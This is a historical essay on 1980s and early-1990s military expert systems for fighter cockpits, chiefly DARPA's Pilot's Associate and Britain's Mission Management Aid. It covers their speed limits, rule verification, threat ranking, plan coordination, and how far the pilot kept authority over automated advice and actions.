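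### Running in real time

Engineers at the 1990 workshop distinguished two meanings of "real time". Flight-control computers may have to update their outputs about 30 times a second, but a pilot reading advice can usually wait a second or two. A cockpit expert system could therefore be many times slower than a flight-control computer and still be fast enough.

Lockheed's system was too slow even by the looser standard. It ran at one-sixth of real time, so advice due in two seconds would take twelve. At the closing speed Air Vice-Marshal Walker gave for two fighters flying head-on, they come a little over a mile closer in two seconds and more than seven and a half miles closer in twelve, so the advice may be out of date when it arrives.

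One remedy was to rewrite the Lisp software in C++ for the programme's second phase, with a plan to move to Ada later. Lisp suited research, but an aircraft needed predictable timing, and a Lisp program may pause at a bad moment to free memory.

Feldmann of Systran had recommended this kind of rewriting in the mid-1980s, but by 1990 the specialists at the workshop thought that converting Lisp to Ada might be harder than people had first expected, and that the resulting program might run inefficiently. An engineer translating a calculation of where a bomb will land can rewrite the same formula in Ada. A Lisp expert system, however, relies on the language to keep track of changing lists of facts and to match rules against them. In Ada the engineers have to write the code for this themselves, and they can lose much of the speed they hoped to gain.

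The other remedy was faster hardware, which Strategic Computing was supposed to supply. Kahn's old office became part of a larger one in 1986, and its Strategic Computing budget fell that year from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. The main cause was laws meant to reduce the federal deficit. Funding for new types of computer fell most, from nearly $40 million in January to less than $25 million by August. Some of the other applications never received the expected parallel machines.

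The Good Science Project nevertheless concludes that computing power grew about as fast as the planners had expected. Roland and Shiman are more critical, finding that the applications mostly failed to connect with the research meant to supply them and made do with commercial equipment to meet their deadlines. Both judgements can be true. Computers became much faster, but a faster experimental machine in a university laboratory was of little use to Lockheed until someone had made it small, rugged and compatible with Lockheed's software. Speech recognition was an exception. It improved steadily, and a version of it reached the Pilot's Associate.

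### Uncertain data and enemy manoeuvres

A faster computer would not have solved every problem. According to the Good Science Project, the Pilot's Associate could not recognise certain manoeuvres and accurately predict the resulting geometry, which seems especially serious for a system meant to advise on combat.

Geometry here means where each aircraft will be, which way it will point and how far apart the two will be, which largely determines who can shoot at whom. Suppose an enemy fighter 20 kilometres away begins to turn left. Its pilot may be starting an attack, avoiding a missile or going home. For the first few seconds the three turns can look almost the same on radar, and measurement errors make them even harder to tell apart. A program that decides early will often be wrong, but if it waits for a clearer picture, the pilot it is advising loses time that may matter more than the advice.

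Human pilots face the same ambiguity, but they can act on a provisional guess and drop it when the next glimpse of the enemy contradicts it. The Pilot's Associate had to do the same across five modules, each of which might already have based conclusions on the guess. If the situation assessment module revised its interpretation of the turn, the tactics and the route might have to change too, and the pilot might see one recommendation replace another within seconds.

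Banks and Lizza listed reasoning with uncertainty, modelling the pilot and software development tools among the areas that "lacked sufficient research" to build the system as its designers had imagined it.

### How do you check a rule base?

The other major gap Banks and Lizza identified was in verification and validation, which they warned was "quickly becoming a program issue". Verification is checking that a program meets its specification, and validation is checking that it does what the user needs.

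Engineers can judge a bombing computer's accuracy by measuring its misses on a range. The almost philosophical statement of work for the Pilot's Associate set no comparable measure of good tactical advice. Someone would have had to decide what counted as a correct recommendation before anyone could verify that the system gave it.

A checking program can find some faults without deciding that. It can search a rule base for pairs of rules with the same conditions but opposite conclusions, for circular chains of rules, and for conditions that no fact can satisfy. These searches are worth doing, but a rule base can pass them all and still give bad advice.

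The invented missile example shows how. Its rule R4 recommends chaff and a hard turn if the threat is urgent and chaff remains. Imagine that an engineer, worried about fuel, adds this rule:

- R6: IF the threat is urgent AND fuel is low AND a friendly airfield is near, THEN recommend heading for the airfield.

When several rules match, the example's interpreter chooses the one with the most conditions, so it chooses R6, which has three, over R4, which has two. A pilot who is short of fuel near a friendly airfield, with a missile battery about to fire, will now see advice to go home and nothing about chaff. R6 sounds sensible and does not contradict R4, which is unchanged, so an expert who reads the rules one at a time may approve every one of them. The fault appears only in a test where the conditions of both rules hold together.

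Even thirty true-or-false facts make more than a billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. Many of those combinations could never occur in flight, so engineers can concentrate on the plausible and dangerous ones. But someone has to identify these, and if the pilots who supplied the rules do it, they are likely to overlook the same cases they missed when supplying the rules.

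The problem also weakened DARPA's argument that users could change the rules quickly. R6 can be typed in within a minute, but finding out how it affects the other rules may take far longer. A squadron that skipped this step would be flying with unchecked advice.

If engineers cannot establish beforehand that the advice is sound, the pilot becomes the last check on it. The pilot then has seconds to judge what the engineers could not settle in months, often knowing less than they do about how the rules fit together.

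### Why it ended

The Pilot's Associate ran through its second phase, apparently without a dramatic cancellation, but never became a working part of an Air Force cockpit. According to the Good Science Project, this became clear around 1991, when the team was struggling to get important functions working in realistic conditions.

After the 1988 demonstration, the Air Force hoped to have a system that could fly missions within three years, or by about 1991. In September 1990, Lizza and colleagues thought the programme would probably lead to further development and a flight test within five to seven years, between 1995 and 1997. The expected date had slipped by at least four years, and the goal was now only a flight test.

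DARPA became more skeptical of artificial intelligence in the late 1980s, but that may not be why the Pilot's Associate ended. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, believed that intelligent machines were possible in theory but that the field did not yet have the ideas it needed. He compared the effort to trying to row to the moon, where adding rowers would not help. Schwartz ended the land vehicle project, and the budget for research on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. DARPA had also added four new applications by 1987, which left less money for each of the original three.

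A lack of money does not look like the main cause, though the cuts cannot have helped, especially since they fell on the sort of research that Banks and Lizza found lacking. The Air Force was an enthusiastic customer and managed much of the program itself, and Lockheed reached a second phase. Most of the items on Banks and Lizza's list were things that nobody knew how to do. That supports Schwartz's diagnosis, though more basic research in the mid-1980s, as Kahn had wanted, might have shortened the list.

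The Navy's battle management project came from the same plan as the Pilot's Associate and also used expert systems. The developers set up their computers in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed them the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and asked for changes. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some work that took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely to monitor the readiness of its ships.

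The developers had more time and space than a cockpit allowed, and they worked mostly with facts about the Navy's own ships, so they had little need to account for deception. An officer who doubted the result could look into it before acting. The comparison suggests that rule-based software was useful in the 1980s where people had time to check it. Air forces had wanted it to help pilots who had no time, and it was poorly suited to that job.

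### The critics of Strategic Computing

Some computer scientists had objected to the whole plan from the start. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility published *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*. They argued that every computer system, including an artificially intelligent one, may act inappropriately in a situation its designers did not anticipate. War is full of such situations. They thought the plan encouraged false confidence that better technology would remove this limit, and they opposed relying on these systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

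They were also worried about speed. The 1983 plan presented computers as a way to cope with the increasing pace of battle, and suggested that defence against nuclear missiles might have to rely almost completely on automated systems. If each side adopts faster machines because the other has them, people have less and less time to think. On this view, a system that begins by advising can end up making the decisions, even though nobody chose to let it.

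DARPA and the Air Force had two answers, at least for the Pilot's Associate. The first was that the program was research. *The Pilot's Associate* says one objective was to provide an application in which to test basic technologies and give them direction. A laboratory prototype that fails in an unexpected situation harms nobody and may teach its builders something. The second answer was that a person would remain in control. "The pilot is in charge" was the first principle that Lizza and colleagues set out for the system.

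The programme's history supports part of the critics' technical argument. The engineers did not find a satisfactory way to verify the rules, and some enemy manoeuvres defeated the software. The Air Force itself reached these conclusions after five years of work by people who wanted the system to succeed. It is less clear that the limit was as fundamental as Ornstein, Smith and Suchman believed. The system already had trouble with speed and with manoeuvres that its designers knew about, so the demonstrations never fairly tested it in unexpected situations.

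The critics were also right about where some of the work would lead. Their organisation had predicted that the land vehicle, which DARPA presented as a scout, would become a machine that attacked targets. The vehicle did not, but in 1986 DARPA added a "smart weapons" project to Strategic Computing, for machines that would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines. In 1988 it began another project to help prepare and revise plans for nuclear war. One aim was to cut the time needed to retarget strategic weapons from eight hours to three minutes, even during an enemy strike. This was very close to the loss of thinking time that the critics feared.

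DARPA's defence that this was research also has some support. Banks and Lizza wrote that the programme had often needed technology that did not exist, and they saw finding these gaps as part of its purpose. Lockheed learned how to coordinate several expert systems, and nobody put an unverified one into combat. But this defence is almost too convenient as a justification for the money, because if a working system and a list of missing technology both count as success, no result could have shown the project to be a mistake. A better test is whether the research programme then filled the gaps, and Roland and Shiman's account suggests that, apart from speech recognition, it mostly did not.

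The assurance that the pilot would be in charge is harder to judge. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman doubted that a person could stay in control as machines and battles became faster, and the Pilot's Associate was a good opportunity to test this. An experiment could have given pilots some bad recommendations in real time and counted how many they rejected. The first two major demonstrations could not include such a test because the software was too slow and the pilot had too little to do.

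## How did the software get from a sensor contact to a recommended response?

Britain's Mission Management Aid was designed to reach a recommendation in three stages. It would combine sensor reports into one picture of the aircraft's surroundings, identify the objects that mattered most, and produce several plans for dealing with them, including a preferred one. The project was a joint venture between British Aerospace, Smiths Industries, three GEC companies and the Royal Aerospace Establishment at Farnborough, a government research centre. J. R. Catford of GEC Avionics described it on the partners' behalf at the 1990 workshop whose proceedings Wright Laboratory published.

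A team of fifteen had spent three years on the work. Three of them had a significant background in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, and one had flown fast jets for thousands of hours. They were prototyping the main functions on Symbolics Lisp machines and planned to move them to a real-time simulator. The first missions were attacks on ground targets, in which a small group of aircraft would cross part of Europe using radar and other emitting sensors as little as possible.

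An invented engagement shows how the stages fit together. One of these aircraft is flying low towards an enemy airfield when two other aircraft appear ahead. Contact A is 40 kilometres away and crossing from left to right. The warning receiver has detected its radar and classified it as a type that enemy fighters carry. Contact B is 15 kilometres away and approaching with its radar off. Another aircraft in the attacking group has sent B's position over the data link, but nobody has identified B.

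### Building one picture

Catford's team called the first picture the alpha scene. The software built it through sensor fusion, using the aircraft's own sensors, messages from outside and an onboard tactical database. It first worked out which reports referred to the same object, then combined their data on that object, such as its position and identity. The alpha scene also included confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true values probably lay.

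Matching the reports is difficult. A warning receiver can usually tell the direction of a radar much better than its distance, but even the direction is imprecise. If it may be wrong by five degrees either way, a radar 40 kilometres away could be anywhere across a strip seven kilometres wide. If the data link reports an aircraft in that strip and the software wrongly matches the two reports, it will label an aircraft that may be friendly as carrying an enemy radar. If the software wrongly keeps the reports apart, the pilot will see two aircraft where there is one, and the planner may route him around a fighter that does not exist.

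At the same workshop, Mark Hicks and Ian Ross of British Aerospace reported interviews with eight of the company's test pilots, who had 31,400 hours in fast jets between them. All eight wanted an accurate combined picture but doubted that a machine could produce one. The pilots suggested that they would trust the machine only if repeated trials showed that its picture was better than their own. They also wanted it to give a confidence level, for example "I'm 70% sure this is a Flanker" (a Soviet fighter).

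The pilots' "nightmare" was an aircraft that gave them plenty of clear tactical information that was wrong because an enemy had fooled its sensors. Showing confidence levels would not solve this. A good deception produces the signals that the software is programmed to identify as a real threat, so it may raise the confidence level.

### Ranking the threats

The second stage, situation assessment, turned the alpha scene into a beta scene, a list of objects ranked by threat. The software first set aside aircraft identified as friendly. It then used intelligence loaded before the flight to help evaluate every hostile or unknown object, both as a threat and as a possible target. Ranking unknown objects is sensible for self-defence, but it means an aircraft can reach the top of the list before anyone knows whose it is.

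Catford did not publish the ranking method. The following formula is only an illustration and does not come from any of the projects. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

Score = probability of hostile identity × lethality × imminence

Lethality is how much harm the contact could do, and imminence is how soon it could do it. The two contacts might score as follows.

| Contact | Probability hostile | Lethality | Imminence | Score | Rank |
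|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crossing at 40 km | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 2 |
| B, approaching at 15 km | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 1 |

B comes first because it is so close, although the software is less certain that it is an enemy. This order is reasonable for deciding what to guard against, because a nearby enemy could kill a pilot who ignored it, while turning away from a friendly aircraft only wastes some fuel and time.

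If the display shows only that B is first and A second, the pilot cannot tell that B is as likely to be harmless as hostile, or how close the ranking was. If another report lowered B's probability of being hostile from 0.5 to 0.44, B's score would drop to about 0.356 and A would move to the top. A pilot who knew this would have good reason to spend the next few seconds identifying B.

Showing the pilot the scores would not help much, because very different contacts can have the same score. A third contact, with a 0.9 probability of being hostile, a lethality of 0.9 and an imminence of 0.5, would also score 0.405. The pilot would have some time to deal with that contact, but little time to deal with B. If he fires at B, there is a 50 per cent chance that he is attacking something that is not hostile, against 10 per cent for the third contact. The list could therefore help him decide what to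 avoid but be dangerous to use for choosing targets.

The order also depends on how the designers defined the scales, because no instrument measures imminence. If they had given a crossing fighter at 40 kilometres an imminence of 0.6 instead of 0.5, A would have scored 0.432 and ranked first, although nothing about either aircraft had changed.

The British team planned to let pilots see the information that explained or qualified the advice. Catford thought this would be particularly important in evaluating the system and training pilots to trust it. It would probably help less in a fight, because the pilot would first have to suspect that something was wrong with the ranking and then have time to look for the reason.

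British Aerospace had also developed its own tactical aid for air combat, COMTAC, which Norman Mitchell described at the workshop. It used the same names for its stages, and reduced the alpha scene to a manageable beta scene by removing friendly aircraft, calculating which enemies would come within engagement range first, and taking account of how they were behaving. A final calculation kept a balance between the number of threats and the number of targets. The pilot could still display the full alpha scene, a useful safeguard against losing sight of a contact that the software had rated unimportant.

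### Writing the plans

In the third stage, the Mission Management Aid produced several plans, called gammas, and marked the preferred plan as gamma star. The planner took into account the mission's objectives, the value of each target, the danger of each threat, and the weapons and countermeasures available. Each plan contained a three-dimensional route and a proposal for using weapons and countermeasures. The software turned the route into a list of waypoints for the navigation system. The pilot could accept or reject all or part of a plan and could ask to see the alternatives.

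For the invented engagement, the planner might produce these three:

- **Gamma star:** turn west behind a ridge with the radar off, prepare to jam A's radar, rejoin the original route after 20 kilometres, and fire at neither aircraft.
- **Second plan:** turn towards B, switch on the radar, fire a missile, release flares while turning away, and continue to the airfield with less fuel.
- **Third plan:** abandon the airfield and attack a secondary target to the south, away from both aircraft.

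Each plan is easy to understand, but the second omits the even chance that B is not hostile. That uncertainty was clear in the alpha scene and affected the ranking in the beta scene, but it could be missing from the plan recommending that the pilot fire. Catford does not say whether the plans would have displayed it.

According to Mitchell, COMTAC built its plans by calculating several ways to attack each aircraft in the beta scene, including different approach paths, missile launch points and escape routes. It checked that the pilot's radar would keep the target in view, calculated the missile's maximum and minimum firing ranges, and estimated the chance of a kill at different ranges. It also looked for chances to attack a second target on the way.

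COMTAC then ran many of the same calculations from the enemy's side. For a given path, it calculated when enemy aircraft and missile batteries could fire at the pilot and how likely they were to succeed, and lowered its estimate of his chance of survival accordingly. It then raised that estimate to account for evasive manoeuvres, jamming and decoys. This produced a set of options, each combining an attack with the enemy's likely response and a defence against it.

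The pilot could go through the options in order of preference. When he chose one, the display drew a tunnel of rectangles for him to fly through, with markers showing when he could fire. British Aerospace wanted the whole calculation to take less than a second, so that the options would stay current as the fight changed.

Much of this is closer to a bombing computer than to the rule-based prototypes of the mid-1980s, but COMTAC also had to assume how the enemy would react. Mitchell's example is that bombers were more likely to fly straight on and fighters more likely to turn and attack. This may be right as a general rule, but a bomber crew that knew of the assumption could turn instead. The software would combine such assumptions with the missile data, and the pilot would see a ranked option without knowing how much its rank depended on each.

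The development workstation gave British Aerospace a good way to look for weaknesses of this kind, because an operator could take over any simulated aircraft, including an enemy, and change its manoeuvres or launch decisions. The company was also installing COMTAC in simulated cockpits. Formal assessments with pilots were still to come, so Mitchell gives no results from them.

### Two rules for hiding from a radar

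The public descriptions of the Pilot's Associate, unlike those of the British projects, include two of the system's rules, both for a manoeuvre called the Doppler notch. Keith Levi and four colleagues at Honeywell published them in a paper on the tactics planner in Lockheed's version of the system.

A Doppler radar can pick out an aircraft from the ground behind it by how fast the aircraft is approaching or moving away. If the aircraft flies at right angles to the radar's line of sight, it is neither approaching nor moving away, and the radar may lose it. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second on a heading 70 degrees away from the direction of the radar is still approaching at about 86 metres a second. At 90 degrees its approach speed is zero, and the pilot has to fly in a circle around the radar to keep it at zero.

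In ordinary English, the two rules are:

- IF a missile site's radar is tracking the aircraft, THEN select the Doppler notch plan.
- IF the aircraft's heading is not close enough to a right angle from the site, THEN suggest a heading that is.

A related rule in the paper treats any heading within 7.5 degrees of a right angle to the site as close enough. If the site were due north and the pilot were heading 070, the planner would suggest a turn to 090, or due east. It would then keep checking the site's radar and report success only when the radar had stopped tracking and gone back to searching.

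The full reasoning is that being tracked is dangerous, so the pilot should make the aircraft harder to detect, and against a Doppler radar he can do this by staying at a constant distance. Levi and colleagues explain that the engineers left these steps out of the working system to make it faster. The planner could therefore advise a turn to 090 without storing why the turn should work. The researchers suggested keeping the full reasoning in a separate training system, where inexperienced pilots could learn it on the ground. That would help a pilot recognise the standard manoeuvre, but it could not help him judge in flight whether the manoeuvre suited a particular site.

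Test pilots interviewed by Hicks and Ross said that if an automatic tactics system reported a missile site, a pilot would wonder whether it was really a missile site, whether it had run out of missiles, and whether it was only switching on its radar to deceive him. The first rule does not address these doubts; it requires only a radar in tracking mode. Turning is probably still right, since the pilot has no time to settle these questions and an unnecessary turn usually does little harm. It would be much harder to defend a rule that recommended firing on the same evidence.

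According to Levi and colleagues, two Lockheed engineers turning tactics into rules could also write the same plan quite differently, and so could one engineer on different days. The Honeywell team was developing a program that could derive a plan from a single simulator flight and general knowledge of aircraft and radars. The program's version of the Doppler notch included an item that an engineer had accidentally left out when writing the plan by hand. The omission had caused a fault that went unnoticed for a long time. The team had not yet shown that the method worked for more complicated tactics.

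Neither rule covers weapons. Catford, Mitchell and Levi's team described how their systems compared threats or planned responses, but none published a rule for recommending a missile launch or the numbers used to rank threats. Secrecy is a likely reason, because some of this material would have revealed how British and American pilots fought and how well their missiles worked. An outsider can follow the stages from contact to recommendation, but cannot check whether a system would have ranked A and B correctly or when it would have advised the pilot to fire.

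### A map of danger

McDonnell's ground-attack version of the Pilot's Associate relied more on geography. Lizza, Banks and Whelan describe it in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991). The situation assessment module worked out whether a missile site was searching or tracking, how long until the aircraft came within range, and when the site could first fire. The module used these results to set the threat's priority.

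The module also supplied a danger map. For every point on the ground, the map combined how lethal the known threats were with whether they could see an aircraft flying there at 200 feet. A mission planner searched the map for a good route, first choosing widely spaced waypoints and then filling in the path between them. It also adjusted the speed and checked the fuel so that the aircraft would reach its target on time.

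When a new missile site appeared, the tactics planner chose between a long-term response, replanning the mission to avoid the site, and a short-term one, evading it immediately. In the version that McDonnell demonstrated in early 1989, the choice depended mainly on distance, with nearer sites leading to evasion. If the dividing line were 30 kilometres, for example, a site at 29 kilometres would lead to an escape manoeuvre even if a hill hid the aircraft from it. A fixed distance is quick and easy to test, but it leaves out much of what a pilot would consider.

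The danger map in that demonstration was also less responsive than it looked. Lizza, Banks and Whelan report that the computers took several minutes to calculate it before the simulation started. A later version could update the map during the mission. It also added a library of standard attacks, which the planner adapted to the situation, and a countermeasures planner, which chose manoeuvres and marked the points where the aircraft should jam a radar or release decoys.

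### Keeping the advice consistent

The conflicts between modules that caused problems in the Pilot's Associate could also arise in the invented engagement. The mission planner would recommend keeping the radar off because the mission depends on staying hidden, while the tactics planner would recommend turning it on because the pilot would need it to attack B.

Lockheed used the plan and goal graph, the network linking the pilot's actions to plans and goals. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) calls it the key to the system's architecture. Rouse, Geddes and Hammer wanted the Pilot's Associate to make recommendations in combat without stopping to question the pilot, so the software had to infer his intentions from his actions.

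A small invented graph for this engagement might look like this:

- **Main goal:** destroy the airfield and return.
  - **Goal: reach the airfield unseen.**
    - Plan: follow the valley. Actions: stay low, keep the radar off.
  - **Goal: deal with contact B.**
    - Plan: hide. Actions: turn west behind the ridge, keep the radar off.
    - Plan: attack. Actions: turn towards B, switch on the radar, select a missile.

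Suppose the pilot turns towards B and switches on the radar. The software searches the graph for a plan that includes both actions and finds only the attack. It can then stop advising radio and radar silence, show the missile's range, and have the mission planner calculate a new route from where the fight is likely to end. If the pilot turns west with the radar off, the software infers that he is hiding and removes the advice about missiles. In both cases, all the modules then use the same plan.

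This is a clever way to save a busy pilot from answering questions, but it depends on the software inferring the right plan. If the valley bends towards B, a turn in that direction fits both following the valley and attacking. The software can wait for another action, which delays its advice, or it can guess. A wrong guess is especially harmful because the software will remove the advice the pilot needs. The pilot might also do something sensible that nobody put in the graph, such as turning towards B for a few seconds to identify it by eye. Victor Riley of Honeywell told the 1990 workshop that one of the critical unanswered questions was what happens when an electronic crewmember misreads the pilot's intent.

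McDonnell used a similar structure called a task network. It divided the work of the pilot and the software into tasks and subtasks, and recorded what had to remain true for each one to make sense. When something changed, the software tried to solve the problem at the lowest level it could. If one sensor failed, for instance, it might only need to choose another. If the aircraft no longer had enough fuel to reach the target, the problem would pass to the System Executive, which could order a new plan and change the modules' priorities and deadlines.

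Either structure could make the advice consistent without making it correct. If the software has misidentified B, its modules can produce a fully coordinated plan to attack a friendly aircraft. Consistency may even hide a useful warning. When two human advisers disagree, the pilot learns that the decision is close and may look at the evidence again. If the software settles the disagreement before it shows him anything, he sees a single plan with no sign of doubt. A display could briefly show the strongest alternative and why the software rejected it, although reading this would take some of his attention.

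### Judgements made before take-off

COMTAC chose a preferred plan by weighing the value of a successful attack against its risk, using what Mitchell called a tactical value function. The function assigned different values to shooting down bombers, fighters and radar aircraft, and another to the pilot's own survival. Mitchell acknowledged that changing these values could change the recommendation from an attack with few kills and no risk to one with many kills and more risk.

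He did not publish the function, but an invented one shows the effect. Suppose an option's value is the expected number of enemy aircraft destroyed, plus the pilot's chance of survival multiplied by the number of kills his own aircraft is worth. A cautious option has 0.2 expected kills and a 98 per cent chance of survival, while a bold one has 1.1 expected kills and an 85 per cent chance of survival.

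| Value of own aircraft | Cautious option | Bold option | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kills | 0.2 + 5 × 0.98 = 5.10 | 1.1 + 5 × 0.85 = 5.35 | Bold |
| 10 kills | 0.2 + 10 × 0.98 = 10.00 | 1.1 + 10 × 0.85 = 9.60 | Cautious |

The enemy, the missiles and the pilot are the same in both rows. The recommendation changes because somebody has decided that losing the aircraft would be worse. Both settings could be justified, since a commander might accept heavy losses to stop a raid on a city but not to shoot down a few fighters on an ordinary patrol. But a pilot who sees only the bold option at the top of the list cannot tell whether it ranks first because the opportunity is unusually good or because of a number somebody chose on the ground.

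Mitchell wrote that the user could change the values to suit the stage of the war and the mission's aims. He did not say whether the user would be the pilot, the squadron or a higher headquarters. In the Mission Management Aid, the objectives came from the preflight briefing, so the people who planned the mission would have set at least some of the priorities. Catford listed the stored tactics and threat values among the things that might cause problems.

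The pre-flight planning tool in the Pilot's Associate also let pilots adjust tactics and display preferences. Lizza and colleagues thought pilots would not accept the system without this, but expected squadrons or flights to make most of the choices. How much anyone could change was still undecided, and they admitted it depended more on the programme's schedule and cost than on its design philosophy. A group of aviators called the Operational Task Force advised the designers on what the system should do and how it should behave.

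Engineers inevitably made some of these judgements too. A route planner that can choose between a short, dangerous path and a longer, safer one needs a figure for how many extra kilometres a given reduction in danger is worth. That figure affects how likely the pilot is to die and how likely the mission is to succeed. Catford's team found it very hard to get knowledge from experts without asking well-defined questions, so it built prototypes of the displays and controls and had aircrew choose between them. This method suits designing a display better than setting the value of an aircraft, because aircrew comparing two screens may not realise that the screens reflect different attitudes to risk.

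W. G. Semple of British Aerospace wrote in the AGARD volume that the company then saw its tactical aids as informing or advising the pilot, not acting on their own. The pilot could therefore disagree with the values in the software. In the invented engagement, he could choose the attack on B when the software recommended gamma star, or the reverse. To do so for a good reason, he would need to know how much risk the software was set to accept and how uncertain its assessment of B was.

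## What did it mean for the pilot to accept or reject?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, "the pilot decides" could mean several things. Some designs required explicit consent, meaning the pilot had to approve each recommendation before it took effect. Others let him accept part of a plan, choose among several plans, or set rules before take-off that allowed the machine to act without further approval. Some designers also relied on implied consent, in which the machine acted because the pilot had accepted the mission's aims and rules or had begun to do what the plan required.

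A pilot can refuse a recommendation whether the system needs his approval or only gives him a veto. The two designs differ most when he does not answer. Suppose the software recommends chaff while he is talking on the radio or has blacked out in a hard turn. The aircraft will release the chaff if he only has a veto, but not if he has to approve it first.

The Pilot's Associate combined several of these arrangements. Under the principles Lizza and colleagues set out at the 1990 workshop, the pilot could approve or reject a plan explicitly, before the mission, or implicitly by his actions. He could also ignore it, "with predictable results". That could mean an ignored plan lapsed or went ahead, and the pilot would have to remember which applied to each kind of plan.

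### Accepting part of a plan

In the British Mission Management Aid, the pilot could accept part of a plan and reject the rest. The parts of a plan can depend on each other, so this may not give him more control than a plain yes or no. In the invented engagement described earlier, the preferred plan was to turn west behind a ridge with the radar off and prepare to jam contact A's radar. The pilot might accept the turn but refuse the jamming, because a jammer can give away his presence. If the route relied on jamming to cover a gap at the end of the ridge, he would be flying one that nobody had assessed without jamming. The software would have to recalculate the route and present it for him to accept or reject.

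Catford also wanted the software to "repair" a plan when new data arrived or something unforeseen happened. A pilot who approves a route presumably approves minor corrections to it, but enough corrections may produce a different route. Catford does not say when the pilot would have to accept the plan again. One workable rule would be to ask the pilot whenever a repair added a weapon, switched on the radar or raised the estimated danger by more than a set amount.

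Offering a choice of plans has a different drawback, because the pilot needs time to compare them. Edward Gliatti, who evaluated a 1991 symposium for AGARD, expected future systems to give the pilot choices "from which he makes decisions". A pilot comparing two or three plans can see what he would give up with each, which is hard when he sees only one. But the Mission Management Aid would display its other plans only on request, so a pilot in a hurry would probably answer yes or no to the plan already on the screen.

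### A scale with ten levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. It contains a scale that engineers still use to describe how people and computers divide a task. In slightly simplified form, the levels are:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
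2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
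8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether the person should know what it did.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does the job, whether to tell the person.

Level 5 requires the pilot's explicit consent and level 6 gives him only a veto, so his silence stops the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Level 6 also requires that he have "plenty of time" to use the veto. Someone controlling a slow underwater vehicle may have minutes to stop an action. If a pilot has two seconds to stop one he does not yet understand, the arrangement is much closer to level 7.

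The scale works best for one task at a time. The same aircraft might be at level 8 for moving fuel between tanks and level 3 for firing missiles, so a single rating of "level 5" for the whole aircraft gives little information about the pilot's authority.

### Settings the pilot could change

Krobusek, Boys and Palko addressed this question in *Levels of Autonomy in a Tactical Electronic Crewmember*, a paper for the first international workshop on the subject, in 1988. "Electronic crewmember" then meant cockpit software treated as a second member of the crew. Each level of autonomy was a configuration of the whole system that set how far the machine could act by itself in each function. The pilot could set or reset the level because of "mission planning, anticipated contingencies, or inflight needs".

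Terry Emerson and John Reising of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base quoted this definition in 1990. They contrasted it with usual cockpit design, in which engineers divided the work between pilot and machine early on and then left the division essentially unchanged. They do not list the individual levels, so the three in this table are invented to show how such a scheme could work.

| Function | Level A: cruise | Level B: low flying | Level C: under attack |
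|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing fuel between tanks | Acts and reports | Acts without reporting | Acts without reporting |
| Changing the route | Asks first | Acts unless the pilot objects | Acts unless the pilot objects |
| Releasing chaff and flares | Asks first | Acts unless the pilot objects | Acts and reports |
| Launching a missile | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first |

The pilot can change several permissions at once with one switch or spoken word. This is practical in a fight, when he has no time to go through a menu of functions, but he may permit more than he intends. A pilot who moves from level A to level C because he wants flares immediately has also let the machine change his route unless he objects.

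Emerson and Reising thought that trust became crucial once a computer could have different levels of autonomy and start actions by itself. Drawing on earlier work by Muir, they described trust as beginning with predictable behaviour, growing into a sense that the other party is dependable, and ending in faith that it will remain so. Adjustable levels make the machine's behaviour harder to predict, because the same missile warning would lead to a different response at each of the three invented levels. A pilot who had forgotten which level he had selected might think the machine was behaving erratically.

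In the Pilot's Associate, the pilot could settle many of these permissions with the pre-flight planning tool. Lizza and colleagues compared the result to the unwritten "contract" that two human crew members develop about who does what and when. But the system would also take on tasks in flight, within the limits the pilot had authorised, depending on how busy he was. They admitted that he would "not necessarily know who is responsible for what actions" at any particular time, and left the question of whether this possible confusion was tolerable to real-time testing.

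This admission is awkward for a system whose first principle was that the pilot was in charge, because he can hardly reject an action if he does not know that the machine has taken over the task. Showing him each transfer as it happened would help, but the transfers would come when he was busiest and least likely to look.

### Acting without asking

Emerson and Reising distinguished "active consent" from "implied consent". Their examples of active consent were brief spoken orders. After a system failure the pilot might say "Fix it", and the electronic crewmember would take care of the details. If the mission changed, he might name a railway bridge as the new target. The machine would then work out the navigation, avoid threats, manage the fuel and select the weapons for the attack. In both cases the pilot has clearly consented to a result without approving the individual steps.

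To illustrate implied consent, Emerson and Reising imagined that an enemy had fired several missiles at the aircraft. The pilot sees one of them and tries to dodge it with a violent manoeuvre, which takes most or all of his attention. The electronic crewmember uses chaff, flares and electronic countermeasures against the others without waiting for permission. Emerson and Reising held that the pilot's permission came from the team's acceptance of the mission's objectives and "overall governing rules of operation".

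The example is well chosen because the pilot could not deal with all the missiles himself, he would almost certainly have said yes, and a false alarm would waste only some chaff and flares. Asking him might even distract him from the missile he could see.

It is less clear what the pilot had agreed to beforehand. The designer, knowing what the machine could do, would set limits in its knowledge base on how much work it could take on in each phase of the mission. A pilot who accepted the mission would also accept those limits, perhaps without having read them. If he wanted to save half his flares for the flight home but the rules allowed the machine to use them all, he would not have consented to that in any ordinary sense, because nobody had asked him. The implied consent would be more convincing if he had set the reserve himself, or had at least practised with the rule in a simulator.

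### Did implied consent extend to weapons?

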